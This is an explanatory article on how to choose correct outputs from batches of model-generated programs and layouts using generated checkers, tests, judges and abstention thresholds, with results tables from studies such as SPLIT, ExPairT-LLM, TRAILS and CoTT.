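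GPT-5.4 then wrote 50 checkers per task, using the description, the labelled layouts and any notes from the user. Each checker is meant to cover the whole description. One for the music room requires exactly four chairs and four stands, pairs each chair with a stand, and rejects the room if any pair is more than 1.25 units apart. With many exact limits like this, a checker can easily reject a good room.

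The researchers combined the 50 verdicts in four ways:

- *Equal votes* accepts a layout if most of the checkers that give a verdict accept it.
- *Regression* fits a weight for each checker to the ten labels.
- *Single best* uses only the checker that was most accurate on the ten labels.
- *Weaver's method* weights the checkers using both the labels and their votes on the unlabelled layouts.

The table gives F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row comes from a separate experiment with existing room plans.

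| Tasks | Equal votes | Regression | Single best | Weaver's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 room tasks, average | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 13 poster tasks, average | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Cover for an architecture book | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Film poster with a spiral title | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 5 tasks on existing room plans, average | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

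Weaver's method was best or joint best on 18 of the 26 main tasks. Equal votes were best or joint best on eight. They worked well when most checkers were about equally good, but failed when most were too strict. On the architecture book, the average checker accepted only a third of the right covers, and a majority vote accepted only 3%. Regression and the single best checker recovered almost all of the lost performance, because ten labels were enough to identify a good checker.

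Elsewhere, these two methods often did poorly with ten labels. Regression was the worst method on nine tasks, and using the single best checker was the worst on eight. In the room tasks, only about a quarter of the layouts were right, so ten labels would typically include two or three right ones, which a checker can easily judge correctly by luck. With up to 50 labels, both methods often caught up with Weaver's method, but regression still did not beat it on five tasks.

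Weaver's method also needed the labels, and it failed until Zhang, Jones and colleagues used them to filter the checkers. They kept a checker if its F1 on the labelled layouts was at least 0.5, if at least 75% of the layouts it accepted were right, or if at least 75% of those it rejected were wrong. A checker that rejects everything can meet the last condition when most layouts are wrong, so they also dropped checkers that gave the same verdict on more than 95% of all layouts. The other three methods apparently used the unfiltered checkers, so some of the advantage may come from the filter rather than the weights. Giving the filtered checkers equal votes would be a fairer baseline.

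The ranking also depends on the measure. On the existing room plans, Weaver's method had the highest F1 but the lowest accuracy, 83% compared with 92% for the single best checker. It found more of the correct layouts but also accepted many wrong ones. For one bookshelf task, only 19% of the layouts it accepted were correct. F1 understates how much this would harm a selector that returns one accepted candidate.

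Equal votes might do better under the most-passes rule, which the study did not test. Under that rule, right covers need only more votes than wrong ones, not a majority. In the experiment closest to selection, a generator had up to ten attempts at designing a room. Whenever the combined checkers rejected a layout, the generator saw that layout before trying again. On average over five tasks, a human evaluator approved 65.6% of the resulting rooms, compared with 23.4% of single attempts.

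### Planning how much to sample and check

A third use of labels is to adjust the system around the checkers without changing the checkers themselves. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, runs a pilot on tasks with known answers and uses the results to choose which models to sample from, how many candidates to draw, and how often or how strictly to check them.

The pilot usually consists of 32 candidates per task and model, on a random half of a benchmark's tasks. The planner uses these to estimate how much success rates vary between tasks, how much different models' failures overlap, and how often the checker errs. It then uses the estimates in the success formula, averaged over tasks, to predict the success of every plan that fits the budget, and chooses the plan with the highest prediction. Iyengar then measured how that plan performed on the other half of the tasks.

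The CodeContests pilot covers 70 tasks, or 2,240 programs per model. That is small for a benchmark, but a team would still need trusted tests for all 70 tasks. The tests label the programs, so no one has to label them by hand.

The table shows regret, the number of percentage points by which a method's success rate fell short of the best plan in hindsight. Iyengar set the error rates for the simulated checkers, while the other rows use real tests, judges and patch scores.

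| Decision and data | Planner | Planner assuming independent errors | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and samples, MATH, simulated checker | 0.54 | 1.69 | Strongest model 12.35; equal mix 16.73 |
| Models and samples, CodeContests, simulated checker | 0.82 | 1.01 | Strongest model 0.99; equal mix 3.62 |
| Models and samples, CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 1.46 | Strongest model 0.94; equal mix 2.33 |
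| Judge calls, MATH-500 | 0.06 | 0.23 | One call 0.10; nine calls 1.69 |
| Judge calls, GPQA | 0.02 | 0.53 | One call 2.58; nine calls 3.84 |
| Strictness, SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | | Threshold of 0.5: 2.62; no checker 3.58 |

The planner came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan, while every fixed rule that Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. On MATH, where the losses were huge, a small budget doesn't cover even one sample from Llama 3 70B, so the rule "use the strongest model" returns nothing. The planner instead draws three samples from the 8B model and solves 36% of the problems, but a sensible engineer would probably do the same without a pilot. With real tests on CodeContests, the planner's lead over the strongest-model rule was only 0.3 points and not statistically significant.

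Regret on CodeContests is low partly because even the best plans solved few problems. With the public tests as the checker, the planner solved 2.9% of the problems on the smallest budget and 15.3% on the largest, while the best plans solved 3.2% and 16.5%.

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. Let S(c) be the true success rate of plan c, and let e(c) be the planner's estimate minus S(c). If the planner chooses plan ĉ and the best plan is c*, then ĉ must have at least as high an estimate as c*, so

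S(c*) − S(ĉ) ≤ e(ĉ) − e(c*).

A forecast error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their ranking. On CodeContests with public tests, the largest forecast error among the plans averaged 6.0 points, about ten times the regret.

### What the simplifying assumptions cost

Errors that differ between plans do not cancel out. A planner that assumes errors are independent overvalues mixing models and repeating checks. For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on MATH, assuming independence gave a predicted gain of 5 points from combining the two, while the full planner predicted 2.4. The actual gain was 1.6 points, because the two models mostly fail on the same problems. Overall, assuming independence multiplied regret by 1.2 to 4.8.

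Using one error rate for all tasks can also make a planner overestimate the benefit of extra judge calls or set the wrong threshold. On GPQA with 16 candidates, using nine judge calls instead of one raised success by 3.3 points. A planner with average judge rates predicted 7.3 points, while one that kept each pilot task's own candidates and judge rates predicted 3.3. On SWE-bench Verified, the model that scores patches is more lenient on easy issues. A planner that ignored this set too strict a threshold for 16 attempts, and its regret rose from 0.33 to 2.36 points.

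For CodeContests, pooled rates gave more accurate forecasts than separate rates for each task, so the more detailed model isn't always better. Iyengar's planner therefore fits both versions on half of each task's pilot candidates and keeps the one that better predicts success for the full pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, this automatic choice had a regret of 0.56, which is reasonable given that the right version isn't known in advance.

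### A new model needs a new pilot

These estimates apply only to the model that produced the candidates. A stronger model's wrong programs pass fixed tests more often, so a team that upgrades its model but keeps the old error rates will trust its tests too much. Iyengar recommends measuring the checker's error rates again whenever the generating model changes.

In an experiment with 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, when the pilot consisted of only a few of the oldest systems, every forecasting method badly underestimated how many issues the later ones would solve. AutoPyVerifier's repaired checks also don't always carry over from one model's outputs to another's. GPT-5.4's set for ComplexFuncBench scored 85.1 on GPT-4.1's outputs and 49.7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, no better than its first draft. Part of that drop may be due to the two models producing different shares of correct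 outputs, which also affects the score. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4's set scored almost the same for both models (79.6 and 78.7).

### Auditing a checker before use

A pilot measures average error rates, but a selector also needs to know whether a particular checker works at all. A short audit can find the most damaging faults:

1. Run a program known to be correct. If the checker rejects it, repair or discard the checker.
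2. Run correct programs that differ in permitted ways, such as using another algorithm, editing another file or returning another valid answer.
3. Run programs with planted faults, ideally one fault each, as well as an empty program.
4. Record crashes, timeouts and missing verdicts separately from rejections.

A known-correct program exposes every checker that rejects all programs, and such checkers cause most of the false rejections in VerifierBench. The variants expose narrower faults, but only if they differ enough from each other. If a checker wrongly rejects one in ten correct programs, five random variants have a 41% chance of revealing the fault, and 20 have an 88% chance. Minor rewrites of one solution would do worse because they may all fail to trigger the faulty condition, as in the Django case.

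Benchmark builders have used these three kinds of program to test their own checkers. Yin and colleagues required all three for every task they kept. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit with 400 valid variations and 800 planted faults on 100 tasks not used to tune the checkers. For structured outputs, the checkers accepted all 376 valid cases and rejected 750 of 752 faulty ones. The two they missed were small numerical changes within the allowed tolerance. These checkers had reference outputs to compare with, which a checker written from a description alone would lack.

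The audit in *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, also has a perfect record, but it is less informative. The checkers accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions only after review and repair, so this figure doesn't show how often the first versions failed. They also accepted all 85 alternative solutions. The faulty submissions were empty deliveries and reports without the required files, which are much easier to reject than a nearly correct program. As a useful precaution, people decided which submissions should pass before they ran the checker, and a second person reviewed those labels without seeing its verdicts.

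Automatic systems tend to run the easier parts of the audit. In Veritas, a probe tests whether a checker crashes or accepts a candidate known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state. If either happens, the system generates a new checker once and keeps it only if it passes the probe. Wrong candidates are easy to obtain, but they can't reveal false rejections. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Veritas's checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, even though every checker had gone through the probe. Zhang, Bai and colleagues conclude that false rejection is the main fault of the checkers that return verdicts.

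Their results also show why crashes should be counted separately. They measured agreement with the trusted verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the command-line tasks, checkers written with a coding tool called pi had the highest kappa of any tool, 0.67, on the candidates they judged. But they gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 candidates, and counting those as errors lowered kappa to 0.05. Fixing a checker that crashes may take only installing a missing library or correcting a file path, while fixing one that wrongly rejects programs means changing the condition it tests. *FlyCatcher* (2026), which generates checkers that monitor running programs, returns a checker only if it passes every validation step, including checks for syntax errors and for tests that take more than 30 minutes. After a syntax error, the model gets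 the error message and tries again.

A model can also write the audit cases. In *AutoCode* (2025), a system that prepares programming-contest problems, a model writes 40 cases, each with an input, a possibly wrong output, the correct output from a reference solution and the expected verdict. It then writes three checkers, and the system keeps the one that gets the most verdicts right. This takes little human effort, but if the model misreads the problem, the same mistake can affect both the expected verdicts and the checkers, so these cases don't replace independent labels.

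These studies support each step as a way to find faulty checkers. Running all four before choosing among generated programs is a recommendation, because the studies measured how well the checkers judged prepared cases, not whether a selector then returned more correct programs. The recommendation is easiest to follow if the task has an older version of the program or a slow but trusted one. Without either, a team can still run an empty program and count crashes on the new task, but it has to run the other steps on similar tasks with known solutions. Results from those tasks show how often the model's checkers reject everything, but not whether the new checker does.

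## Which further checks are worth writing and running?

A checker can pass that audit and still not affect which program is chosen, because a test that every candidate passes doesn't change their ranking by pass count. Further checks should therefore use inputs for which the leading candidates return different outputs.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) gives an idea of how often tests lack an input on which a correct and a wrong program behave differently. It studies generated programs for industrial controllers and uses model-written tests to rank the candidates. In 69 cases, the selection stage failed to return a correct program. In 15 of these, a correct and a wrong program had the same score. In 13 of those 15, the two programs also behaved identically in the observed runs, so correcting the tests' expected outputs couldn't have separated them. In another 28 cases, the wrong program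 had the better score, and more accurate expected outputs might have changed that. In the remaining 26, the tests did not run properly or gave no score.

Tests that catch one known fault may still fail to separate correct candidates from wrong ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a model writes tests for code repairs. One configuration's tests distinguished the faulty code from the reference repair on 59.29% of tasks. They also accepted every correct candidate repair and rejected every wrong one on only 9.21% of tasks. A selector doesn't need tests that meet this stricter standard, because it only has to rank one correct candidate first.

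*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) separates three reasons for a wrong choice: the batch has no correct program, the tests don't distinguish correct from wrong programs, or the selection rule chooses badly despite informative tests. With model-written tests, uninformative tests were the main problem on BigCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, many batches also lacked a correct program. Weighting the checkers, as ACES does, can help only with the third problem.

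### Splitting the leading groups

A selector can look for informative inputs step by step:

1. Run all candidates on many inputs.
2. Group the candidates that return the same outputs.
3. Find an input on which the leading groups differ.
4. Decide which output is right and drop the programs that return another one.
5. Repeat until no further input splits the remaining programs.

Take the earlier task of removing the numbers that have duplicates, where the programmer wants every copy to go. Suppose a model has written ten programs that behave in three ways:

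| Programs | Behaviour | [1, 2, 3] | [5, 5, 7] | [5, 7, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep one copy | [1, 2, 3] | [5, 7] | [5, 7] |
| 3 | Remove every copy (intended) | [1, 2, 3] | [7] | [7] |
| 3 | Remove copies only if they are neighbours | [1, 2, 3] | [7] | [5, 7, 5] |

All ten programs agree on [1, 2, 3], so testing that input doesn't help choose among them. The input [5, 5, 7] splits them four to six. If the selector accepts [7] as the correct output, it drops the four programs that keep one copy. The input [5, 7, 5] then splits the other six, and a second correct choice leaves only the three correct programs. Starting with [5, 7, 5] would have been better, because it separates all three groups and so requires only one choice. Selecting from the largest group, the four that keep one copy, would have returned a wrong program.

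Once an input separates the programs, the model must still choose the correct output. If it reads the description as "keep one copy", it will choose [5, 7] and so select the wrong programs. But the disagreement is easy to show to a person as two concrete outputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses multiple-choice questions of this kind to identify the intended program.

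Ordinary software can generate the test inputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuzzer, a tool that repeatedly changes inputs and saves those that reach new parts of a program. The method runs the fuzzer on one candidate, then runs all the candidates on the saved inputs, with no further model calls. It returns the most central program in the larger of two clusters, so it can still choose a wrong program when the majority is wrong.

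The inputs must also be valid, because correct programs may differ on inputs that the task excludes. For programming-olympiad problems, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) has a model write input generators and several independent validators. The method keeps an input if at least 75% of the validators accept it.

### Choosing an output instead of predicting one

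In *Oracle-guided Program Selection from Large Language Models*, Fan, Ruan and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs on which the candidate programs gave different outputs, then asked a model to choose the most plausible output. In their experiments, models chose the right output from a list more reliably than they predicted it unaided. The list narrows the choice to outputs that some candidate produced, so it may omit the right one.

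The tool LLMCodeChoice improved on CodeT's success rate by 3.6% to 7% on HumanEval and MBPP. It changed both the inputs and the question, so the gain could come from more checks that separate the programs, fewer wrong checks, or both. The chosen examples also exposed ambiguous task descriptions and faulty reference programs in the benchmarks.

If a selector drops a group of programs after one answer from a model, one wrong answer can remove every correct program. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) reduces this risk with a tournament. The approach comes from exact learning, the study of how to identify an unknown concept by asking questions. The method groups the candidates by their outputs on a few inputs and compares every pair of groups. For each pair, a model receives the inputs and both sets of outputs and judges which set fits the task better. The winner gets a point,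 and the group with the most points goes forward.

The model then compares the first program in that group with each of the others. If it classifies two programs as different, it must supply an input on which their outputs differ. Suppose the task is to return the length of a string. A correct program and one that always returns 6 agree on "Banana" but differ on "Apple". The system runs both programs on the proposed input, so it can ignore an incorrect classification. If the outputs differ, it regroups the programs and holds another tournament.

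If the model always answers correctly and the batch contains a correct program, the method provably returns one. To see how the method tolerates mistakes, suppose there is one correct group and ten wrong ones. The model answers correctly 90% of the time when it compares the correct group with a wrong one, and chooses at random between two wrong groups. The correct group then wins nine comparisons on average, and each wrong group wins 4.6. The correct group has more wins than any other group about 86% of the time. If it had to win all ten comparisons, it would succeed only 35% of the time.

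This calculation, like the published guarantee, assumes that mistakes are independent. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen justify this by noting that the model has no memory between calls. But the model can still make the same misreading in separate calls, which would favour the same wrong group across comparisons.

The experiments used 25 candidates per task, five starting inputs from GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o1-mini as the judge. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each method chose a correct program, excluding tasks where all or none of the candidates were correct.

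| Tasks and program writer | Single program | CodeT | B4 | ExPairT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 42.4 | 55.1 | 64.0 | 94.1 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.4 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 91.6 |
| MBPP, Codex | 54.6 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| APPS, Codex | 25.8 | 50.2 | 54.3 | 81.4 |

ExPairT-LLM beat B4 by an average of 13.0 points across 11 combinations of tasks and program writers. But CodeT and B4 used stored tests from the 2024 B4 study, while ExPairT-LLM could consult o1-mini, a much stronger model than those that wrote the programs. Part of the lead therefore comes from the better judge. In another experiment, the same model wrote and judged the programs. There, o1-mini's success rate on LiveCodeBench rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, but the experiment did not include CodeT or B4.

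Most of the gain comes from fewer wrong decisions about outputs. On HumanEval, choosing the largest group instead of running the tournament reduced success by 24.6 points on average. Skipping the search for further separating inputs reduced it by 7.7 points. The five starting inputs had already separated many programs, so the 7.7-point drop understates the total value of separating inputs.

The search for new inputs was less reliable than the comparisons of outputs. With DeepSeek-Coder's programs, o1-mini chose correctly in 96% of comparisons, but it found an input that produced different outputs for only 61% of pairs with one correct and one wrong program. Each wrong program in a group gives another chance to notice a problem. If the group's first program is correct and five others are wrong, the chance of missing all five is below 1%, again assuming independent mistakes. On HumanEval, the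 method used an average of 25.7 questions per task, about one per candidate. It needs deterministic programs that return explicit outputs, so it doesn't directly apply to agents that change a database or repository.

### Judging the output without seeing the code

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) introduces TRAILS, a method in which a model judges one output at a time. A model first uses the task description to list up to three scenarios and write inputs for each. The system then runs the program on each input and shows the model the description, the input and the output, but not the code. It accepts the program if the model approves a large enough share of the outputs. A threshold of 80% worked best overall.

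Hiding the code prevents the model from following the program's logic. In one example, about a coin game between Alice and Bob, the model read a faulty program and accepted Bob as the winner for an input on which Alice should win. It noticed the mistake when it saw only the description, the input and the output "Bob".

Tambon and Papadakis compared TRAILS with a model that reads the code and reasons about it, using three open-weight models and two sets of contest problems. They measured the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With the 80% threshold, TRAILS raised the correlation by 8% to 32% in relative terms. The highest value was 0.66 on LiveCodeBench and 0.43 on the harder set. They chose the threshold on the same benchmarks, so the gains may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. TRAILS used 12 to 22 times as many tokens as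 the model that only reads the code and reasons about it.

The improvement is a reduction in wrong verdicts. The experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from varied inputs and how much from hiding the code. TRAILS judges a single program, so it doesn't look for inputs that distinguish between candidates.

Because TRAILS works with a single program, it can't determine whether a crash comes from an invalid input or a faulty program. It tries to repair the input and eventually discards it, which can hide a bug. One faulty program recursed endlessly whenever its first number was larger than its second. TRAILS discarded those inputs and approved the program based on the rest. A selector with several candidates has more evidence, because an input that most of them handle without crashing is probably valid.

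### Extra effort where programs disagree

A selector can put more effort into finding the expected output for test inputs on which programs disagree. *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CoTT that runs 20 general programs for the task on each test input. If at least 80% agree on an output, CoTT uses it as the expected output. Otherwise, the model writes ten new programs that need to work only for that input, and CoTT uses their most common output.

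For example, one task asks for Eulerian numbers, which count certain arrangements of a sequence. For the input (0, 10), the general programs' most common output was 1, but the right answer is 0. A program written for this input got the right answer by treating zero as a special case, although it was wrong for other inputs. Input-specific programs can also introduce errors. In a task on rounded division, the general programs all gave the right output for 10 divided by −2, but an input-specific program added a needless minus sign. CoTT avoided this mistake because it kept the unanimous answer.

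Lee, Yoon and colleagues tested CoTT with Llama 3.1 8B on versions of HumanEval and MBPP that include five candidates of varying quality for each task. The table shows how often each method ranked the best candidate first and the average cost of writing the tests.

| How the method finds expected outputs | HumanEval | MBPP | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons out the output directly | 42.5% | 42.0% | 6.0 cents |
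| Majority of general programs | 59.8% | 59.8% | 5.8 cents |
| CoTT | 62.5% | 61.6% | 6.5 cents |
| Input-specific programs every time | 63.1% | 58.5% | 7.7 cents |

All four methods used the same inputs, so CoTT's gain of about two to three points over the majority comes from fewer wrong checks. The inputs already separated programs well, because the researchers had developed them from inputs on which trial programs disagreed. Writing input-specific programs every time took more compute and did worse on MBPP.

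CoTT uses agreement among the general programs as a measure of confidence, so it never re-examines a mistake that nearly all of them share. Lower agreement triggers an extra step, but that step can repeat the mistake. In the earlier table of ten programs, at most 40% agree on any one output for [5, 7, 5], which is low enough to trigger the extra step, but a model that tends to keep one copy would probably do so again.

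### Cheap filters before slow tests

Running tests can be slow, especially with hundreds of candidates and a large test suite. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tried to save time by using small reward models to score programs without running them. They also tried running a few tests first and scoring only the programs that passed. The table shows results on CodeContests for choosing among 64 programs generated by Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B.

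| Method | Correct program chosen | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 6.3% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 17.1% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then the reward model | 18.1% | 66 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 |

Overall, filtering before scoring was 11.64 times as fast as running every test and 8.26% less accurate. On CodeContests, most of the benefit came from the ten tests. Adding the reward model raised success by only about one point over choosing the most common surviving program and nearly halved the speed.

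The tests helped by distinguishing programs that look alike. The reward model often gave high scores to programs with small faults, such as using ordinary division where the task needed integer division, or removing items from a list while looping over it. Wrong programs that the tests removed had an average rank of 65 out of 128 in the reward model's ordering. Programs with syntax errors ranked much lower, at 97 on average, so removing them changed little. Random subsets of tests filtered about equally well, probably because many wrong programs fail on ordinary inputs. Searching carefully for inputs on which programs behave differently is more useful later, among the programs that survive.

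These were the benchmarks' trusted tests, so a program that failed one was certainly wrong. Generated tests may be wrong, so a first filter that used them would need to tolerate some failures.

### Training models to write better tests

Another approach is to train the test writer. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) reward a test for how much its verdicts reveal about the programs' quality, which they measure with trusted tests. Rewarding tests that many programs pass would instead encourage trivial tests. A test earns nothing if all programs pass it, all fail it, or better programs tend to fail it. They also remove tests whose verdicts match those of another test on every program. Using their trained 7-billion-parameter model in CodeT raised success by 3.5 points, but the model had also become better at writing programs.

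Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, train a model to write correct tests first, then tests that also distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. In stage one, the model earns a reward when a known-correct program passes its test. In stage two, a specific wrong program must also fail the test. Starting with stage two didn't work well because the untrained model almost never earned a reward. The same model also learns to write programs, which provide up-to-date mistakes for its tests to catch.

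Their analysis shows why both goals matter. Let r be the share of tests that wrongly reject a correct program. For each wrong program, consider the share of tests that accept the correct program and reject the wrong one, and let c be the smallest of these shares. Each test adds one to the correct program's lead with probability at least c and reduces it by one with probability at most r. The average lead after m tests is therefore at least m(c − r). If c is greater than r, the tests are independent and at least one of the N candidates is correct, Hoeffding's inequality gives

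probability of choosing a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−m(c − r)²/2).

This bound has the same form as the earlier guarantee for counting passes, with c − r in place of average discriminative power. It is more conservative because it allows for a wrong program passing every wrong test. With CodeGen's tests, r is about 0.7 and c about 0.18, so the bound doesn't apply, even though the tests' average discriminative power is positive. The bound is also loose for small batches. With 16 programs and 16 tests, as in one of the main experiments, it guarantees nothing unless c exceeds r by at least 0.58.

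In practice, 16 tests still helped. On TACO, a set of contest problems, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of the problems with a single program and 35.4% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, a gain of 11.3 points. Before training, this selection raised the rate from 14.4% to 18.7%, a gain of 4.3 points. On LiveCodeBench, selection added 11.8 points after training and 14.5 before, though the trained model started from a higher success rate and had less room to improve.

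Xu and colleagues also compared stage one alone with the full training. On TACO, they first removed the programs that failed a trusted test, then used the generated tests to help choose among the rest. The generated tests added 0.9 points after stage one alone and 3.1 points after both stages. Most of the extra gain from stage two came from more separating tests, since stage one had already trained the model to avoid wrong tests.

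## When should a selector ignore its checkers or return nothing?

Better tests help only if there is still a choice to make between correct and incorrect programs. In *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, İşcan (2026) tried 26 methods of improving on the first program that passes the public tests. None produced a significant gain with small models.

The study used three code models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight programs per task, and every method had access to the same programs, the task description and the public tests. Methods that requested new programs had to stay within the same total budget. Hidden tests determined whether the returned program was correct. The first-accepted rule was the baseline.

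The 26 methods included choosing the program that behaves most like the others, training a classifier to predict correctness, having the model repair its programs, adding hints to the prompt, and moving samples from easy tasks to hard ones. Asking the model to refute and revise its own program solved 60 of 80 tasks, compared with 55 for the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another method, which eliminated programs that behaved suspiciously, removed 47 of 170 correct programs that had passed the public tests.

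The table shows how many tasks each method solved on two standard benchmarks. "Agreement" chooses the passing program whose outputs most often match those of the others. "Best possible" returns a correct program whenever one passed the public tests.

| Benchmark and model | First accepted | Agreement | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164 tasks), DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 29 | 29 | 29 |
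| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 114 | 116 | 120 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 126 | 127 | 133 |
| MBPP+ (370 tasks), DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 128 | 129 | 139 |
| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 199 | 202 | 216 |
| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 259 | 260 | 275 |

Agreement solved up to three more tasks than the baseline, too few to distinguish from chance. To meet the study's criterion, a method had to gain at least six tasks and lose none. Even a perfect selector could have gained only seven on HumanEval+, so a useful but imperfect one would have failed. Most of the other methods ran only on benchmarks of 80 tasks or fewer, where a moderate gain is easy to miss.

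### Why there was so little to gain

On hard tasks, the batch often contains no correct program. Of 30 hard tasks, 16 still had none after 16 attempts each. But another 11 had a correct program among the first eight attempts, and İşcan attributes the failures on those tasks to selection.

Programs that pass good public tests also show few signs of being wrong. On HumanEval+, the larger Qwen model wrote at least one passing program for 138 tasks, and the first to pass was correct on 126 of them, or 91%. DeepSeek-Coder's first passing program was correct on 29 of 32 tasks, also 91%. A classifier that used features of the code predicted almost perfectly whether a program would pass the public tests (area under the ROC curve 0.985), but among 255 programs that had passed, it could not tell correct from wrong (0.479, where 0.5 is chance). A classifier based on the programs' behaviour on extra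 inputs did much better, at 0.798, but didn't increase the number of tasks solved, because the programs it preferred already agreed with the selector's choice.

The third reason is that a wrong majority rarely occurs alongside a correct program. If most of the passing programs are correct, agreement already chooses well, so a cleverer rule can help only when the majority is wrong and a correct program is available. İşcan designed 26 tasks around likely bugs to create this situation. The larger Qwen model made the intended mistake on only two, and never in a majority of its programs. With only 26 tasks, the true rate of wrong majorities could still be as high as 11%, and the table suggests that it isn't zero. On MBPP+, the agreement rule returned a wrong program on 10 to 15 tasks per model even though a correct one had passed, though the wrong group need not have been a majority in those cases.

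The only change that increased accuracy was a more tolerant code extraction step, used only when no program had passed. It helped because DeepSeek-Coder often wrote correct code in a form that the test software could not use, for example by naming a function `Add` when the tests called `add`. For that model, the change raised the number of solved tasks from 29 to 41 on HumanEval+ and from 128 to 161 on MBPP+. It added only one to four tasks for the Qwen models. If every candidate fails, the extraction step is worth inspecting before the model or the checker.

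### Larger models and tasks without public tests

These results apply to small models on short problems with good public tests. The study used each benchmark's original tests as the public ones, while an everyday task may come with two examples or none. Without public tests, the first-accepted rule can't be applied, and the natural baseline is a program chosen at random. Selectors have clearly beaten that baseline, as CodeT did on HumanEval. None of the selection rules in the study used expected outputs written by a model, so the study's results don't contradict CodeT's.

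Larger models can still produce wrong majorities, partly because people give them harder problems. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, sampled 30 programs per task from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on contest problems. They grouped all the programs by behaviour, including those that failed public tests. The largest group was wrong in 52% of cases. When the batch contained a correct program, a wrong group was larger than every correct group 12% of the time. A selector can improve results more on such problems than in the small-model study, but it is also more likely to choose a wrong program if it relies on agreement alone.

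### How many tasks show that a selector does no harm?

Before replacing the first-accepted rule, a team would want to know how often the new selector returns a wrong program where the old rule returned a correct one. Suppose this happens on a share r of tasks. The chance of seeing no such case in n independent tasks is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. To rule out a rate above 5% with 90% confidence, this chance must be at most 10% at r = 0.05:

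0.95<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.10, so n ≥ ln 0.10 / ln 0.95 ≈ 44.9.

Supporting the 5% claim therefore takes at least 45 tasks if none of them shows harm, and at least 77 if one does. With 32 tasks and no harm, the limit is 6.9%. A 1% limit requires at least 230 tasks without harm. The same calculation applies to a system that sometimes returns nothing, if n counts only the tasks it answered and "harm" means a wrong answer.

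### Returning nothing when programs disagree

Code models can still write wrong programs under the simplest safeguard, an instruction to decline when unsure. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes models that did so despite a prompt to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". Asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, one model wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares.

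*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri, 2025), an MIT thesis, uses agreement between programs instead. For each LiveCodeBench task, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku wrote 50 programs each, and GPT-4o wrote test inputs without expected outputs. The system groups programs with identical outputs and returns one from the largest group if that group's share of all programs reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise, it returns nothing.

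A randomly chosen program was wrong about 65% of the time, and a program from the largest group was wrong 49% of the time. With τ = 0.34, the system answered 36.8% of the tasks, with a reported error rate of 2%. With τ = 0.57, it answered 15.6% and made no errors. These percentages of tasks answered exclude seven tasks that allow several right outputs. On all 219 tasks, the system answered 31% with τ = 0.34 and 15% with τ = 0.57.

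The 2% is probably a share of all tasks rather than of the returned answers. A third threshold has a reported error rate of 1%, but the system answered only 54 tasks there, so even one error would be almost 2% of the answers. If 2% means up to four of the 212 tasks, as many as 5% of the 78 answers at the threshold with that rate could be wrong. That would still be a large improvement. The error-free result covers 33 answers, which would support an upper limit of 6.7% on the error rate with 90% confidence if the threshold had been fixed in advance, but Ravuri chose it on the same tasks.

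The thesis also includes a guarantee, which concerns the size of the group. Suppose that a group's true share, with unlimited sampling, is C. The probability that its share among n sampled programs reaches a higher threshold τ is at most

exp(−nD), where D = τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C)).

A group with a true share of 40% would contain 57 or more of 100 programs at most 0.3% of the time. But the programs in a large group can still share a misreading, as in the duplicates example.

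On HumanEval, four wrong programs passed the agreement threshold, and Ravuri traced all four to misread descriptions. One task, for example, asks for numbers to be sorted by the sum of their digits but doesn't explain how to treat negative numbers. With a clarifying sentence added to each description, the model solved all four tasks with high agreement.

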